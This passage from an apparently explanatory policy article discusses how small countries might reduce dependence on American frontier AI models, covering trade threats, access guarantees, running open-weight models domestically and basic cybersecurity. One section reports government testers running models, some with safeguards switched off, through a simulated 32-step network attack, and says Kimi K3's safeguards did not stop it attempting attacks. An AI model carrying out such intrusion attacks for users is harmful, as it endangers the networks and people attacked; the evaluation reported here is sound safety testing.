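The tax wasn't worth the risk of a US tariff. Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States roughly C$600 billion of goods a year, so a tariff of just 1% would come to C$6 billion a year.

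In August 2025 Trump extended the threat to countries whose digital laws he considered discriminatory against American companies. He mentioned limits on chip exports as well as tariffs. A frontier safety rule would be vulnerable to such threats. It raises no money, and much of its benefit goes to people in other countries, so a finance minister has little reason to defend it against carmakers and farmers.

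But a tax takes money from American companies every year, while requiring them to send Ottawa the documents they already prepare for California costs them almost nothing. Washington would also find it awkward to punish Canada for a rule that American states impose. Trade pressure is therefore a bigger obstacle for the EU, which requires more of companies, than for a small country that copies SB 53.

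### Can small countries protect themselves?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries combine several protections, since few can afford to train a frontier model. The first, a negotiated guarantee of access, is cheap, and even a promise of 30 days' notice would have helped in June. But only the US government can give a guarantee worth having, because a developer can't promise to disobey an export order.

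Allies may not believe such a promise. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, an ally for decades, still paid for its own satellite navigation system.

A country could also run models on computers within its borders, an approach called sovereignty over inference. This protects it from a remote shutdown only if it has the models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private, so most countries would need to use open-weight models.

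Those models are better than many governments assume. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, on a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to cross. On average it reached step 17, and it finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and finished six or seven attempts in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models.

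If losing access to American models cost a country $10 million a day, a 19-day cut-off would cost $190 million. An open-weight model that could do three-quarters of the work would reduce the loss to about $48 million, making the threat of a cut-off much weaker. Nobody can switch off a copy that the country has already downloaded. But if the model is Chinese, China could stop its companies from releasing the next version, and the United States might object to an ally using Chinese models at all.

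This protection carries a safety risk. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and Moonshot can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A government that moved its hospitals to open-weight models would be less exposed to American pressure, but American developers would have less reason to listen to it because it would no longer be their customer.

The researchers also recommend better basic security, which doesn't have that drawback. Most successful attacks still exploit old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A country that fixes these weaknesses needs frontier models less urgently for its defence, whoever controls the models.
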